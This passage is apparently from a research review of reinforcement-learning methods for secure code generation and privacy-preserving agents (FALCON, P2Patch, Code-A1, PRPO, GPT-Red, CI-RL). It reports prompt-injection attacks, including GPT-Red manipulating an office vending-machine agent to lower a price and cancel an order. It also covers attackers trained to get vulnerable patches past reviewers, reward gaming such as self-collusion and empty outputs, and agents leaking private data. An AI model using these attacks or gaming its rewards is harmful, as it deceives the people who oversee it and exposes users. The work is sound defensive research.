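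If no detector fires, simple rules clear traces that show nothing suspicious. During repair, a language model judges the remaining traces. It sees each trace and the task description but not the code, and must label the trace "secure" or "insecure". A program counts as insecure if any of its traces does. Le and colleagues leave the model judge out of training and use only the fixed rules there.

Some flaws are hard to detect even with a trace. FALCON's detector for missing authorisation needs the task to establish who may not see the protected data, so it has the same trouble as static analysers when nobody has written down the access policy. None of the 21 detectors compares running times, so training would probably not penalise the timing flaw in Django's password check.

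### Why "no evidence" differs from "secure"

FALCON reports a program as secure if at least one valid probe ran and none exposed a violation. If every probe was invalid or failed to reach its target, it reports "no evidence". Without this distinction, a program whose attackers never got their scripts to work would look as secure as one that withstood ten attacks.

During training, FALCON gives both results the full security reward to avoid repeatedly penalising correct code. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite rule for a system that repairs known vulnerabilities. The system classes each attack on a patched program as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and gives the patch no credit for an inconclusive attack. Otherwise, they argue, it would reward agents for deleting the attack's supporting files or leaving the project unable to run.

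The two rules suit different situations. P2Patch accepts its first attack only after the attack has worked on the original program. If that attack no longer runs after a patch, the patch may well be the reason. A FALCON probe may never have worked on any program, and it may fail because the attacker wrote it badly. Withholding reward would then penalise the policy for the attacker's mistake.

Under GRPO, the choice often makes no difference. If a task's probes are all faulty, all eight attempts gain or lose the same amount, so their relative scores don't change. The choice matters when the probes can call the code in only some attempts, because the other attempts keep their reward. The functional half of the reward limits this problem, since code that the probes can't call will often fail the unit tests too.

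Like ReaL's, FALCON's training reward averages security with the share of unit tests passed, so an empty program and a working but vulnerable one can both receive 0.5. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues score agents on 250 audit-and-repair tasks by multiplying the two results, each 0 or 1, so both programs would score 0. Multiplying gives no credit for secure code that doesn't work, but it also gives a policy less to learn from while its code is rarely both secure and working.

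### How accurately the verifier judges a run

Le and colleagues tested the verifier separately from the attacker. They ran CWEval's own tests, for which the correct verdicts are known, on programs written by three GPT models. The last column of the table shows *J*, the gap between the two flagging rates.

| Method | Evidence | Insecure cases flagged | Secure cases flagged | Correct verdicts | *J* |
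|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash check | Trace | 68.34% | 2.16% | 83.05% | 0.66 |
| Crash check and detectors | Trace | 97.38% | 2.33% | 97.54% | 0.95 |
| Crash check, detectors and GPT-5-mini | Trace | 99.83% | 2.73% | 98.68% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | Trace | 99.82% | 23.92% | 87.99% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | Source code | 71.95% | 50.43% | 61.16% | 0.22 |
| CodeQL | Source code | 33.58% | 17.95% | 56.68% | 0.16 |

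GPT-5.2 was almost 27 percentage points more accurate when it read traces than when it read source code. Two other models improved by 16 and 18 points. Judging a trace only requires assessing one run that has already happened, rather than predicting how the program might behave on many inputs. Using GPT-5.2 to read traces also cost about half as much, because its answers were shorter. With GPT-5.2 as its judge, the full verifier cost about one-fourteenth as much as having the model read the source code, since fixed rules settled most cases.

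The comparison somewhat favours traces, because the correct verdicts describe individual runs. CodeQL analyses the program without the input, so a correct warning about the program could count as an error if the input did no harm. The detectors may also do worse on weaknesses outside CWEval's 31 types. Le and colleagues state that they wrote each detector from MITRE's description and tuned none of them on benchmark results.

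False alarms can also add up across probes. If the fixed rules wrongly flag 2.33% of secure runs and the errors are independent, a secure program that faces seven probes has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. The errors probably aren't independent, because harmless behaviour that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger another. Fewer secure programs may then be flagged overall, but some styles of secure code would lose reward nearly every time.

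### Finding an attack that works

The accuracy figures measure how well the verifier judges the runs it receives, not whether the attacker finds a damaging run. If the attacker can break only half of the flawed programs, roughly the other half will keep their security reward, even if the verifier never makes a mistake.

Le and colleagues varied the attacker and the number of probes on code that GPT-5.4 had written for CWEval. When GPT-5.4 was also the attacker, it exposed a violation on 20.17% of tasks with one probe and on 40.34% with 10 to 20 probes. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the attacker, the share rose only from 14.29% to 16.81%. These results rely on FALCON's own verifier to identify successful attacks, so false alarms may account for some of the increases. Telling GPT-5.4 the correct type of weakness made almost no difference, but telling it the wrong type lowered its success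 rate from 26.89% to 16.81%.

A program that blocks one working attack may still be open to another. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. One agent wrote a working attack, another patched the program until it blocked the attack, and the first agent then attacked the patched program. In 41% of runs, it found another attack that worked. The success rate didn't fall in later rounds, although few runs got that far. The rate for attacks that were more than variations on old ones could be lower than 41%, because the system rejected only exact repeats.

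*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) also warns that a patch can block every replayed attack and pass every test while the underlying defect remains reachable another way, as in the mruby example.

### Repair results on SusVibes

Le and colleagues also used FALCON to help agents repair their code on SusVibes, the benchmark of 186 tasks in large Python projects. If an attack succeeded, the agent received the attack's input, the trace and the reason for the verdict, and tried again. FALCON checked each task's code up to five times. The repairs changed the code but not the model's weights, so the experiment tests FALCON as feedback rather than as a training reward. The table shows averages over three agent programs. On this benchmark, code must also work to count as a security pass.

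| Model | Functional pass rate | Security pass rate | Gain in security pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.09% → 46.59% | 12.36% → 17.20% | 4.84 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.82% → 70.97% | 20.25% → 25.27% | 5.02 points |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.54% → 63.62% | 19.00% → 22.22% | 3.22 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.90% → 82.61% | 20.79% → 24.91% | 4.12 points |

The security gains amount to about six to nine tasks out of 186, and functional correctness also improved slightly on average for every model. By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which types of weakness to avoid on SusVibes, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose by 3.3 points, but functional correctness fell by 1.6 points.

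FALCON helped much more on shorter tasks. It raised Func-Sec@1 by 22.5 to 25.2 points for three sizes of GPT-5.4 on CWEval and on SecCodeBench-V2, where each of the 98 tasks concerns a single function. Le and colleagues don't test why the gains on SusVibes are smaller, but several differences between the tasks probably contribute. Reference solutions average about 175 edited lines on SusVibes and 10 on CWEval. A probe may also have to set up part of a large project before it can reach the flaw. If no probe succeeds, the loop ends and the agent's code stays as it is.

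Repair is also harder once an attack has succeeded. The agent has to find every place that needs the same protection without breaking the feature. A solution that closes the security hole still doesn't pass on security if the feature doesn't work, and more than half of GPT-5.4-mini's solutions didn't work. The small gain from Zhao and colleagues' hints also suggests that knowing the type of flaw is often not enough to avoid it.

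The choice of attacker may also matter. In these experiments, the same model wrote the code, attacked it and judged the undecided traces. A model that overlooked a risk while programming may overlook it again while attacking.

### Detectors, running costs and reused probes

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count 956 active weaknesses in the October 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue and place 694 of them in classes that suit tasks with exploit-based checks. The others include 102 that concern hardware design and 115 that concern code quality, such as missing documentation, where no exploit could succeed on a flawed project and fail on a repaired one. FALCON's detectors cover 33 identifiers, equivalent to less than 5% of the 694, although they include many common ones. In repair, the model judge can catch violations that the detectors miss, but in training those violations go unpunished unless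 they cause a crash.

Extending the coverage takes human labour. For their benchmark, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues prepared exploits and functional tests for each task, had panels of models examine attempted repairs, and reviewed every task by hand. They added checks where incomplete repairs had passed and replaced checks that had rejected valid repairs.

Running the attacks also takes a lot of compute. With Le and colleagues' training settings of 64 tasks per update and eight attempts per task, five to ten probes per attempt would require 2,560 to 5,120 runs per update, even if every program had only one target. If the probes were new for every attempt, a model would also have to write thousands of scripts per update.

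To avoid that expense, Le and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write one set of probes for each training task, based on solutions from the untrained model. They reused the probes for 50 passes through the tasks, so each set was used on about 400 attempts. They acknowledge that the policy may learn to resist the attacks in the set while remaining open to others. The trained policies still improved on held-out tests, so they learned something more general than resistance to those attacks.

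The P2Patch experiments suggest that fresh attacks on each patch would help more than a single working attack. Iranmanesh and colleagues measured the average share of held-out attacks that each patch blocked, counting only attacks that the project's official fix also blocks. The share was 78.1% when no attack guided the repair. Making the agent block one working attack added 2.7 percentage points, which was not a statistically detectable gain. Attacking each new patch as well added a further 3.8 points, a statistically detectable gain. The comparison somewhat understates the value of the first attack, because the researchers counted three vulnerabilities without an accepted patch as zero. The full procedure cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single repair without attacks.

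## Opponents trained alongside the model

A policy can learn to get past FALCON's reused probes or SecCoderX's fixed judge, because neither changes during training. A trained opponent is an attacker, tester or critic that learns alongside the policy. Once the policy has fixed a weakness, the opponent gains nothing by probing it again and has to find another.

Researchers have arranged this contest in different ways, and success in one doesn't imply success in the others. Training a code writer against a tester that looks for bugs in its programs produces a better code writer. Training a reviewer against an attacker that tries to get vulnerable patches past it produces a better reviewer. Training an agent against an attacker that tries to divert it from its task produces an agent that is harder to manipulate.

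### How a fixed tester goes stale

In *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) measured how quickly a tester becomes less effective against a code writer that trains against it. Their method, UTRL, takes two copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, one as tester and one as code writer, and trains them in turns on competitive-programming problems. The tester writes test cases, each with an input and an expected output. UTRL ignores any case that a known correct solution fails. The tester's main reward is the share of the code writer's solutions that fail at least one of the remaining cases.

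In the first round, this reward levelled off after about 50 steps. Lee and colleagues then froze the tester and trained the code writer to pass its tests. The share of the code writer's solutions that the tester caught fell from 62.6% to 37.5%. Some of the fall reflects better code, but the finished code writer still passed all the benchmark's own tests on only 15.3% of tasks, so most of the solutions that the tester let through were probably wrong. More training raised the tester's catch rate to 44.7%, and a third round added little.

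The code writer did benefit from this contest. It reached 15.3%, close to the 15.9% the same model reached when trained on the benchmark's tests. Training on tests by GPT-4o left it below 12%. *ATGen* keeps the tester's task hard differently, by having the opposing model write increasingly difficult bugs. According to the paper, static training data imposes a "fixed-difficulty ceiling" on what testers can learn to find.

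### Code-A1: a code model against a test model

In UTRL, the tester sees only the problem description, whereas in *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) the tester reads each solution before writing tests for it. For every problem, the code model writes eight solutions, and the tester writes several sets of five tests for each solution. Code-A1 runs the tests on a reference solution, corrects wrong expected outputs, and discards tests that crash the reference or repeat another test.

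The two models have opposed rewards. Let *new* be the share of the new tests that a solution passes, *old* the share it passes of the tests that earlier solutions failed, and *valid* the share of the test model's tests that were valid as written. The rewards are

*R*(code) = ½ (*old* + *new*),

*R*(test) = ½ · *valid* + ½ · ½ (*old* − *new* + 1).

Suppose a solution passes 80% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, all of them valid. The code model gets a reward of 0.6 and the test model gets 0.85. If the solution had passed every new test, the code model would have received 0.9 and the test model 0.7. The test model's reward includes a validity term because a tester rewarded only for making code fail produces erratic tests. When Wang and colleagues removed the term, a combined score for the tests' validity and bug-finding power fell from 7.14 to 3.94. When validity was the only goal,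 the test model wrote trivial tests.

The old tests come from a store of past failures, which Wang and colleagues call the Mistake Book. A test enters when a solution fails it, and a counter tracks how often that happens. Each later pass lowers the counter, and the test leaves the store when the counter reaches zero. Without the store, the smallest model's score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, fell from 72.69% to 69.66%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting, since a code model trained against only the latest tests can bring back bugs it had already fixed.

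The researchers compared Code-A1 with training on human-written tests and with self-play, in which one model writes both code and tests. The table shows the average percentage of correct solutions on three programming benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained | Human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
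| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scored highest at every size, but its lead over human-written tests was at most about one point. Such a lead could come from catching bugs that the human-written tests miss. For example, a solution to a problem about finding three numbers with a given sum passed all the human-written tests, although it returned duplicates on some inputs. The trained test model learned to write lists with many repeated numbers, which exposed the bug.

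Better tests seem to explain more of this lead than an opponent that keeps adapting. Wang and colleagues trained a fresh 1.5-billion-parameter code model on a fixed set of tests from the finished test model. It scored 56.75%, 0.52 points above the model trained on human-written tests and 0.20 below full Code-A1.

Code-A1 targets functional bugs and is a poor fit for security because it depends on a reference solution. Suppose the reference for the customer lookup pasted the name into the SQL query. A test with the name O'Brien would crash the reference, so Code-A1 would discard the test that exposes the flaw.

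### Collusion when one model plays both sides

Code-A1 uses two models because a single model rewarded for both writing code and testing it could cheat. If it could see its own code while writing the tests, it could write easy ones and make up the lost testing reward with a higher reward for its code. Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion. They argue that it would happen but don't measure it, because their self-play model never sees the code when it writes tests.

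Hiding the code from Code-A1's test model lowered the smallest code model's average from 56.95% to 55.00%, below the 55.88% of self-play. Using separate models therefore brought no advantage by itself. The benefit came from letting the test model read the code, which the separation was meant to make safe.

Another protection against collusion is an outside standard of correctness, which is needed anyway because trained opponents can find new inputs but can't establish the right answers. In *ACE* (2026), one model alternates between writing solutions and writing inputs meant to break them, but the system also runs every solution on trusted tests, so a model that wrote only easy inputs would still have to pass those tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced a method called CURE, also trains one model for both tasks and warns that rewards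 from generated tests can break down when the tests are inaccurate. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that CURE still needs trusted tests during training and that UTRL still needs reference programs.

### Attackers against reviewers

In security, a working exploit can replace the reference solution. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) used exploits to train attackers against code reviewers, with a method called Peer-Relative Policy Optimization (PRPO). The attacker receives part of a real web application, a development task and a type of weakness. In 70% of scenarios it must write a patch that completes the task and contains the weakness, and in the rest it must write a clean one.

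The attacker earns a reward only if its patch applies, builds, passes the tests and completes the task. If the patch is supposed to be vulnerable, a prepared exploit must also succeed against the running application. The reward for a patch that meets these conditions is 1 − *q*, where *q* is four reviewers' average confidence in the correct verdict. If the reviewers are on average 70% confident that a vulnerable patch is vulnerable, the attacker earns 0.3. On clean patches, the attacker earns more when the reviewers wrongly suspect a flaw, so the reviewers also practice on harmless code that looks risky.

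Running the exploit matters because a static analyser would have rewarded some attackers for supposed flaws that could not be exploited. In a set of 600 patches, the analyser flagged 18.3% of those that no exploit worked against.

Reviewers receive more reward for confident, correct verdicts and lose reward for false alarms. PRPO weights patches so that vulnerable and safe ones count equally overall, although vulnerable ones are more common in training. Pahwa and colleagues also trained a version that searches a whole repository. It receives extra reward for naming the line where an attacker's input enters the program and the line where it does harm. Nobody has to label these lines, because the successful exploit has already passed through them.

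PRPO trains four attackers and four reviewers, each a small set of adjustable weights added to one frozen model. It compares different policies on the same scenario, whereas GRPO compares several attempts by the same policy. If two attackers earn 0.6 and 0.2 on one scenario, the first scores +0.4 and the second −0.4, which cancels out the scenario's difficulty.

Pahwa and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of vulnerable patches flagged and the share of clean patches cleared, so guessing gives 50%.

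| Reviewer | Application used in training | Four unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised training | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one reviewer | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| PRPO | 87.0% | 64.8% |

When the attacker was frozen, the reviewer reached 60.8% on the unseen applications, so most of PRPO's 5.5-point gain over supervised training depended on the attacker continuing to learn. Claude Opus 4.8, whose weights stayed fixed while it built up a library of written advice, scored 60.4%. *J* is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. PRPO's reviewer has a *J* of 0.74 on the application it trained on, but only about 0.30 on unseen ones.

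The repository version, a separate model with 9 billion parameters, was tested on 172 published security advisories for projects outside its training set. It located the flaw in 23, compared with 10 after supervised training and 7 with no training. Among the 31 hardest advisories, it located the flaw in one, while the strongest published agent did so in seven. These counts don't include false reports.

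PRPO is meant to produce a reviewer, and the only models in the contest that learn to write code learn to write vulnerable code. A developer could use the reviewer as a learned judge to reward a code writer, but Pahwa and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show that such training would make generated code safer.

### What an alert is worth when flaws are rare

Half of the patches in these tests were vulnerable, a far higher share than a reviewer would see in ordinary work. PRPO's reviewer catches 84% of vulnerable patches and flags 10% of clean ones on the training application. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 patches were vulnerable, it would catch 84 of the 100 vulnerable patches and flag 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 84 of its 1,074 alerts would be correct, a precision of 7.8%. If 5% of the patches were vulnerable, precision would be 30.7%.

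The reviewer does worse on unfamiliar code. At a threshold that flags 10% of clean patches, it catches 53.0% of vulnerable ones in the unseen applications. If 1% of patches there were flawed, its precision would be about 5%.

Catching more flaws would barely help. If a reviewer caught every flawed patch but still flagged 10% of clean ones, only about 9% of its alerts would be correct. For half of its alerts to be correct at the original catch rate of 84%, it could flag no more than about 0.85% of clean patches. Pahwa and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold according to how common flaws are in the project.

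Low precision mainly burdens the people who check the alerts. *J* matters more when the verdict is a training reward, as with SecCoderX's judge.

### GPT-Red: an attacker against agents

In an indirect prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent may read, for example to upload a private document. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI has trained models to carry out both kinds of attack. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), it described using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent.

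OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger successor, in which the attacker, GPT-Red, trained at the same time as a varied group of defender models. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a web page or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red earns reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earn reward for resisting it and completing their original task. If defenders were rewarded only for resisting attacks, they could earn that reward by ignoring everything they read.

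GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI released, was not one of the defenders in that contest. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red first and then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 trained against a fixed opponent. However, OpenAI has trained stronger attackers for successive models since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders can't use its skills.

OpenAI tested whether those skills carried over by having GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios outside GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. GPT-Red also manipulated a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, lowering a price and cancelling another customer's order.

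The models trained against these attackers have become much more resistant. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. It did less well on indirect ones, with an average attack success rate of 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks resisted then rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the success rate fell about eighteenfold, to 0.21%.

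An outside test showed a smaller improvement. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. This was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about a third as high, 8.5%, for GPT-6 Astra. Measuring success over 15 attempts instead of one doesn't explain the smaller improvement. If each attempt succeeded independently at OpenAI's internal rates, the chance of at least one success in 15 would fall further, from about 44% to 3%. GPT-6 Astra may have become especially good at resisting the kinds of attack that OpenAI's own attackers produce, or Gray Swan's attacks may be harder.

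OpenAI also checked that its models had not become robust by refusing more or doing less, and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected. The published accounts don't compare GPT-Red with an attacker that stayed fixed during training, so it is unclear from them how much training the attacker and the models against each other helped.

### Opponents that settle on one strategy

An attacker that finds one successful trick may keep using it. Pahwa and colleagues report that a single attacker and reviewer tend to collapse onto one strategy, after which neither learns much. The reviewer's training reward can still keep rising, because the reviewer is getting better at beating an opponent that has stopped improving.

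The attackers' success against the current reviewers stayed at about 14% during training. To check whether either side was improving, the researchers tested each against opponents from the start of training. The attackers' success against the original reviewers rose from 19% to 37%, and the reviewers' balanced accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%, so both sides had improved.

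PRPO keeps its attackers varied by holding a tournament every 50 rounds. It removes the policy with the lowest combined score for winning and for differing from its peers, then replaces it with a modified copy or a blend of stronger policies. Without the tournament and the diversity bonus, balanced accuracy on unseen applications fell by 1.2 points. Variety may matter as much as joint training, since an ensemble of four reviewers without any joint training scored 62.2%, slightly above the single pair that trained together.

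OpenAI met the same problem in its earlier work on automated attackers. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that such attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore rewarded an attacker both for succeeding and for differing from its past attempts. GPT-Red's varied defenders may serve a similar purpose, because a trick that works on one model may fail on another.

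### Flaws that no opponent is paid to find

Even a varied group of attackers can earn reward only for violations that the oracle detects. Each of PRPO's exploits tests for one type of weakness, so Pahwa and colleagues had to choose the types before training began. They started with seven and later added five that concern business rules, such as changing a price or skipping a required step. They prepared the exploits themselves because an attacker that wrote its own could earn reward with a check that always reports success.

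Adding the new types, along with six more applications, raised balanced accuracy on unseen applications from 64.8% to 67.6%. Most of the gain came from missing or faulty permission checks, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 69.0%. The reviewer can thus learn about flaws that leave no dangerous operation in the code, provided someone has built an exploit for them. PRPO gives no reward for finding weaknesses that take several steps to exploit or build up over several patches. FALCON's hand-written detectors impose a similar limit, even though its attacker can try any input.

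GPT-Red is limited by its scenarios and by its own abilities as an attacker. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in attacks that hide instructions in images. A model that trains only against GPT-Red would get little practice at resisting either kind.

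## Rewarding agents for not leaking data

An agent can give away private information even when nobody attacks it. In one test scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer the names, sizes and registration numbers of households that need extra rations. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 also included medical notes about malnourished children, which the officer didn't need in order to arrange the rations. Someone must decide which disclosures count as leaks before a reward can discourage such emails.

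### When a disclosure is a leak

Agents often have to share personal information to do their work, so not every disclosure of private information is a leak. To tell the difference, researchers commonly use contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum that defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the context. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and the terms of sharing, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

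Suppose an assistant books a medical appointment for a user with chest pain and adds it to a work calendar that the employer can read. It is appropriate for the assistant to tell the clinic about the chest pain, which the clinic needs to know to choose a doctor and judge the urgency. But mentioning it in the calendar would be a leak, because the employer only needs to know when the user will be away.

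A test that checked only the booking and the time in the calendar would pass even if the calendar entry mentioned chest pain. Noninterference requires that secret inputs never alter public outputs. This would be too strict if the symptom counted as secret everywhere, because the message to the clinic has to depend on the symptom.

### CI-RL: a reward based on keywords

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to make this distinction with a method called CI-RL. Lan's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes the method in detail.

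GPT-4 wrote the tasks. The researchers combined a medium (email or chat), a field such as healthcare or finance, and one of three privacy principles: keep unrelated information confidential, share no more than the task needs, or don't share facts about people who haven't consented. GPT-4 turned each combination into short scenarios and then into full tasks, with names, dates and sometimes old conversations. It also labelled each item of information as needed or forbidden and chose a keyword for it. This produced 729 tasks, with 590 for training, 66 for validation and 73 for testing.

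In one task, a student, Emily, wants to email a tutoring centre. The needed keywords are her name, her course code and "integrals", the topic she finds hard. The forbidden keywords are part of her address, "uncle" (her family is worried about her uncle's illness) and her last grade, "C-". The model receives all the items together, without these labels. It must first reason about whether sharing each item is appropriate, then write the email.

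The reward checks only the final answer. If *A* is the set of needed keywords and *D* the set of forbidden ones,

*R* = (share of *A* that appears) − (share of *D* that appears).

An email that includes all three required keywords but also mentions the grade earns 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A response without separate sections for the reasoning and the answer earns −1. Lan and colleagues trained six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO, using 32 tasks per batch and 16 attempts at each task.

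On the test tasks, Qwen2.5 7B's share of answers with every needed keyword and no forbidden one rose from 29.7% to 48.4%. The other five models also improved. But this score uses the same kind of keyword matching as the reward, so it is weak evidence about leaks that the keywords miss.

### Leakage and helpfulness on PrivacyLens

PrivacyLens, a benchmark for agents that use tools, provides a more independent measure. In each scenario, the agent has already searched sources such as emails and notes and must take a final action, usually sending a message. A language model judges whether the action reveals sensitive information and rates how helpful the action is from 0 to 3. In one scenario, a colleague asks how promotions work, and the agent's search also finds a performance review of an employee, Alice Johnson. The trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen sent only the general description of the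 promotion process.

The figures below come from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, an article by the research group that developed the method. The "prompted" models received instructions to reason about contextual integrity but no extra training.

| Model | Leakage, untrained | Leakage, prompted | Leakage, CI-RL | Helpfulness, untrained | Helpfulness, prompted | Helpfulness, CI-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
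| Mistral, 7 billion | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Leakage fell by 17 to 19 percentage points for three of the models, but they still leaked in about a third of scenarios. Llama's rate didn't fall, probably because it had often done too little to leak anything. Lan reports that leakage among only Llama's helpful actions (those rated 2 or 3) fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

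Other researchers obtained smaller gains. *It Takes Two* (2026) applied CI-RL to seven models, and leakage on PrivacyLens fell by 1.6 to 11.2 points in six of them and rose by 2.4 points in the seventh. Leakage fell by 6.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 16.6 in the table. The study used CI-RL as a baseline for a rival method, so its researchers had less reason to maximize CI-RL's performance.

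PrivacyLens also has faults. Tamber and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user asks the agent to send a fertility clinic the details needed for a consultation. The benchmark marks her available dates and her questions for the doctor as sensitive, so an agent can avoid a "leak" only by ignoring the request.

### Disclosures that keywords miss

Lan calls the keyword reward "simple and auditable but coarse". Tamber and colleagues found contradictions in 37 of the 729 training tasks. One hotel booking lists "250 attendees" as both needed and forbidden, so mentioning the number earns both credit and a penalty. About a tenth of the forbidden keywords have four characters or fewer, such as "john" or "202", and may match unrelated text.

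Rewording causes errors in both directions. If Emily's email says that she barely passed her last exam, the tutoring centre learns roughly what the grade would have told it, but the email isn't penalised because it contains no forbidden keyword. If the email describes her difficulty without the word "integrals", it loses credit for something it did convey. Tamber and colleagues identify this as a weakness in the reward but don't show that models learned to exploit it. Leakage also fell on PrivacyLens, where a model judges the meaning, which suggests that training taught models more than to avoid certain words.

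Recipients can also work out private facts from harmless ones. If the work calendar gives only the clinic's address, and the clinic treats only cancer patients, the employer can guess that the employee has cancer. A list of separate items doesn't cover what they reveal in combination or to someone with outside knowledge.

Leaks can also build up over many messages. *CIMemories*, a benchmark of assistants that remember facts about their users, measures how much forbidden information a model reveals over a series of tasks. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it ran each prompt five times. The model revealed different facts on different runs, so the total leakage can be large even when each message leaks little. CI-RL scores each answer separately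 and does not measure that total.

*It Takes Two* ran a similar test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had leaked about 26% of the forbidden facts at least once, and the CI-RL version about 21%. The version trained with SelfCI, the paper's own method, had leaked less than 5%. SelfCI also trains on individual answers, so better decisions about single messages can considerably reduce the total leaked across tasks. However, a language model generated the benchmark's labels, and some are doubtful. When Tamber and colleagues regenerated them with GPT-5.5, one label marked a job applicant's past violation over medication records as necessary to disclose.

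CI-RL and SelfCI both score only the final response. An agent that types a user's diagnosis into a web search has already disclosed it to the search company, whatever its final message says. *It Takes Two* acknowledges that its experiments do not explore leaks through tool calls, reasoning records and stored memories.

### Withholding too much

If a reward only penalised leaks, an agent could earn the maximum by saying nothing, much as ReaL's first models did by writing empty programs. CI-RL therefore also rewards appropriate disclosure. An answer that reveals nothing earns 0, as does one that reveals everything, since its reward for disclosure is cancelled by its penalty for leaks. An answer can earn 1 only if it includes the appropriate information and leaves out the rest.

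Instructions to reason about privacy reduced Mistral's leakage by 19 points but also lowered its helpfulness from 1.78 to 1.17. CI-RL raised helpfulness to 1.84, with leakage only 2.3 points higher than under the instructions. Lan also varied the weights on forbidden and needed keywords for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. When forbidden keywords counted a quarter as much as needed ones, leakage on PrivacyLens was 38.5% and helpfulness was 2.12. Reversing the weights lowered leakage to 32.3% and helpfulness to 2.01.

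The credit only partly removes the problem because it covers only the listed items. Tamber and colleagues trained three other models with CI-RL and counted how often their messages left out something the task needed. They compared CI-RL with a reward based on the opinions of 599 people, who compared pairs of agents' messages, marked leaks and omissions, and explained their choices. During training, a language model read these people's comments on two earlier messages for the same task, then compared the policy's new attempts. Messages less than half as long as the earlier ones lost reward, which discouraged near-empty replies.

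| Model | Untrained: leaks / omissions | CI-RL: leaks / omissions | Human comments: leaks / omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.0% / 49.4% | 45.2% / 54.4% | 40.8% / 51.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 74.6% / 41.2% | 42.9% / 54.2% | 41.2% / 48.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 4 billion | 56.1% / 53.4% | 38.3% / 61.5% | 28.6% / 51.2% |

CI-RL reduced leaks in all three models but increased omissions by 5 to 13 points. The method that used human comments reduced leaks further, and omissions rose less, or fell slightly for Nemotron. The comparison gives this second method an advantage, because the judges that produced the scores were also given human comments and CI-RL's training tasks involved no tools. Human opinion is also an imperfect standard, because pairs of annotators agreed only 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked.

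SelfCI separates the two aims during training. The model learns to match two versions of itself, one given reasons for sharing the needed items and one given reasons for withholding the forbidden ones. When the researchers used only the second version, the model protected private information but left out more of what the task required. When they used only the first, it included more of what the task required but leaked more private information.

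### Loyal Agents: when the other party wants the information

The tutoring centre has no reason to ask about Emily's family life, but a landlord negotiating the rent would like to know how much a tenant can afford. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for such situations. They built 6,700 scenarios, including price negotiations, complaints and job applications, in which the other party could use private facts against the user. Each scenario lists what the agent needs to say and the facts it should protect, each with a severity of 1, 2 or 3.

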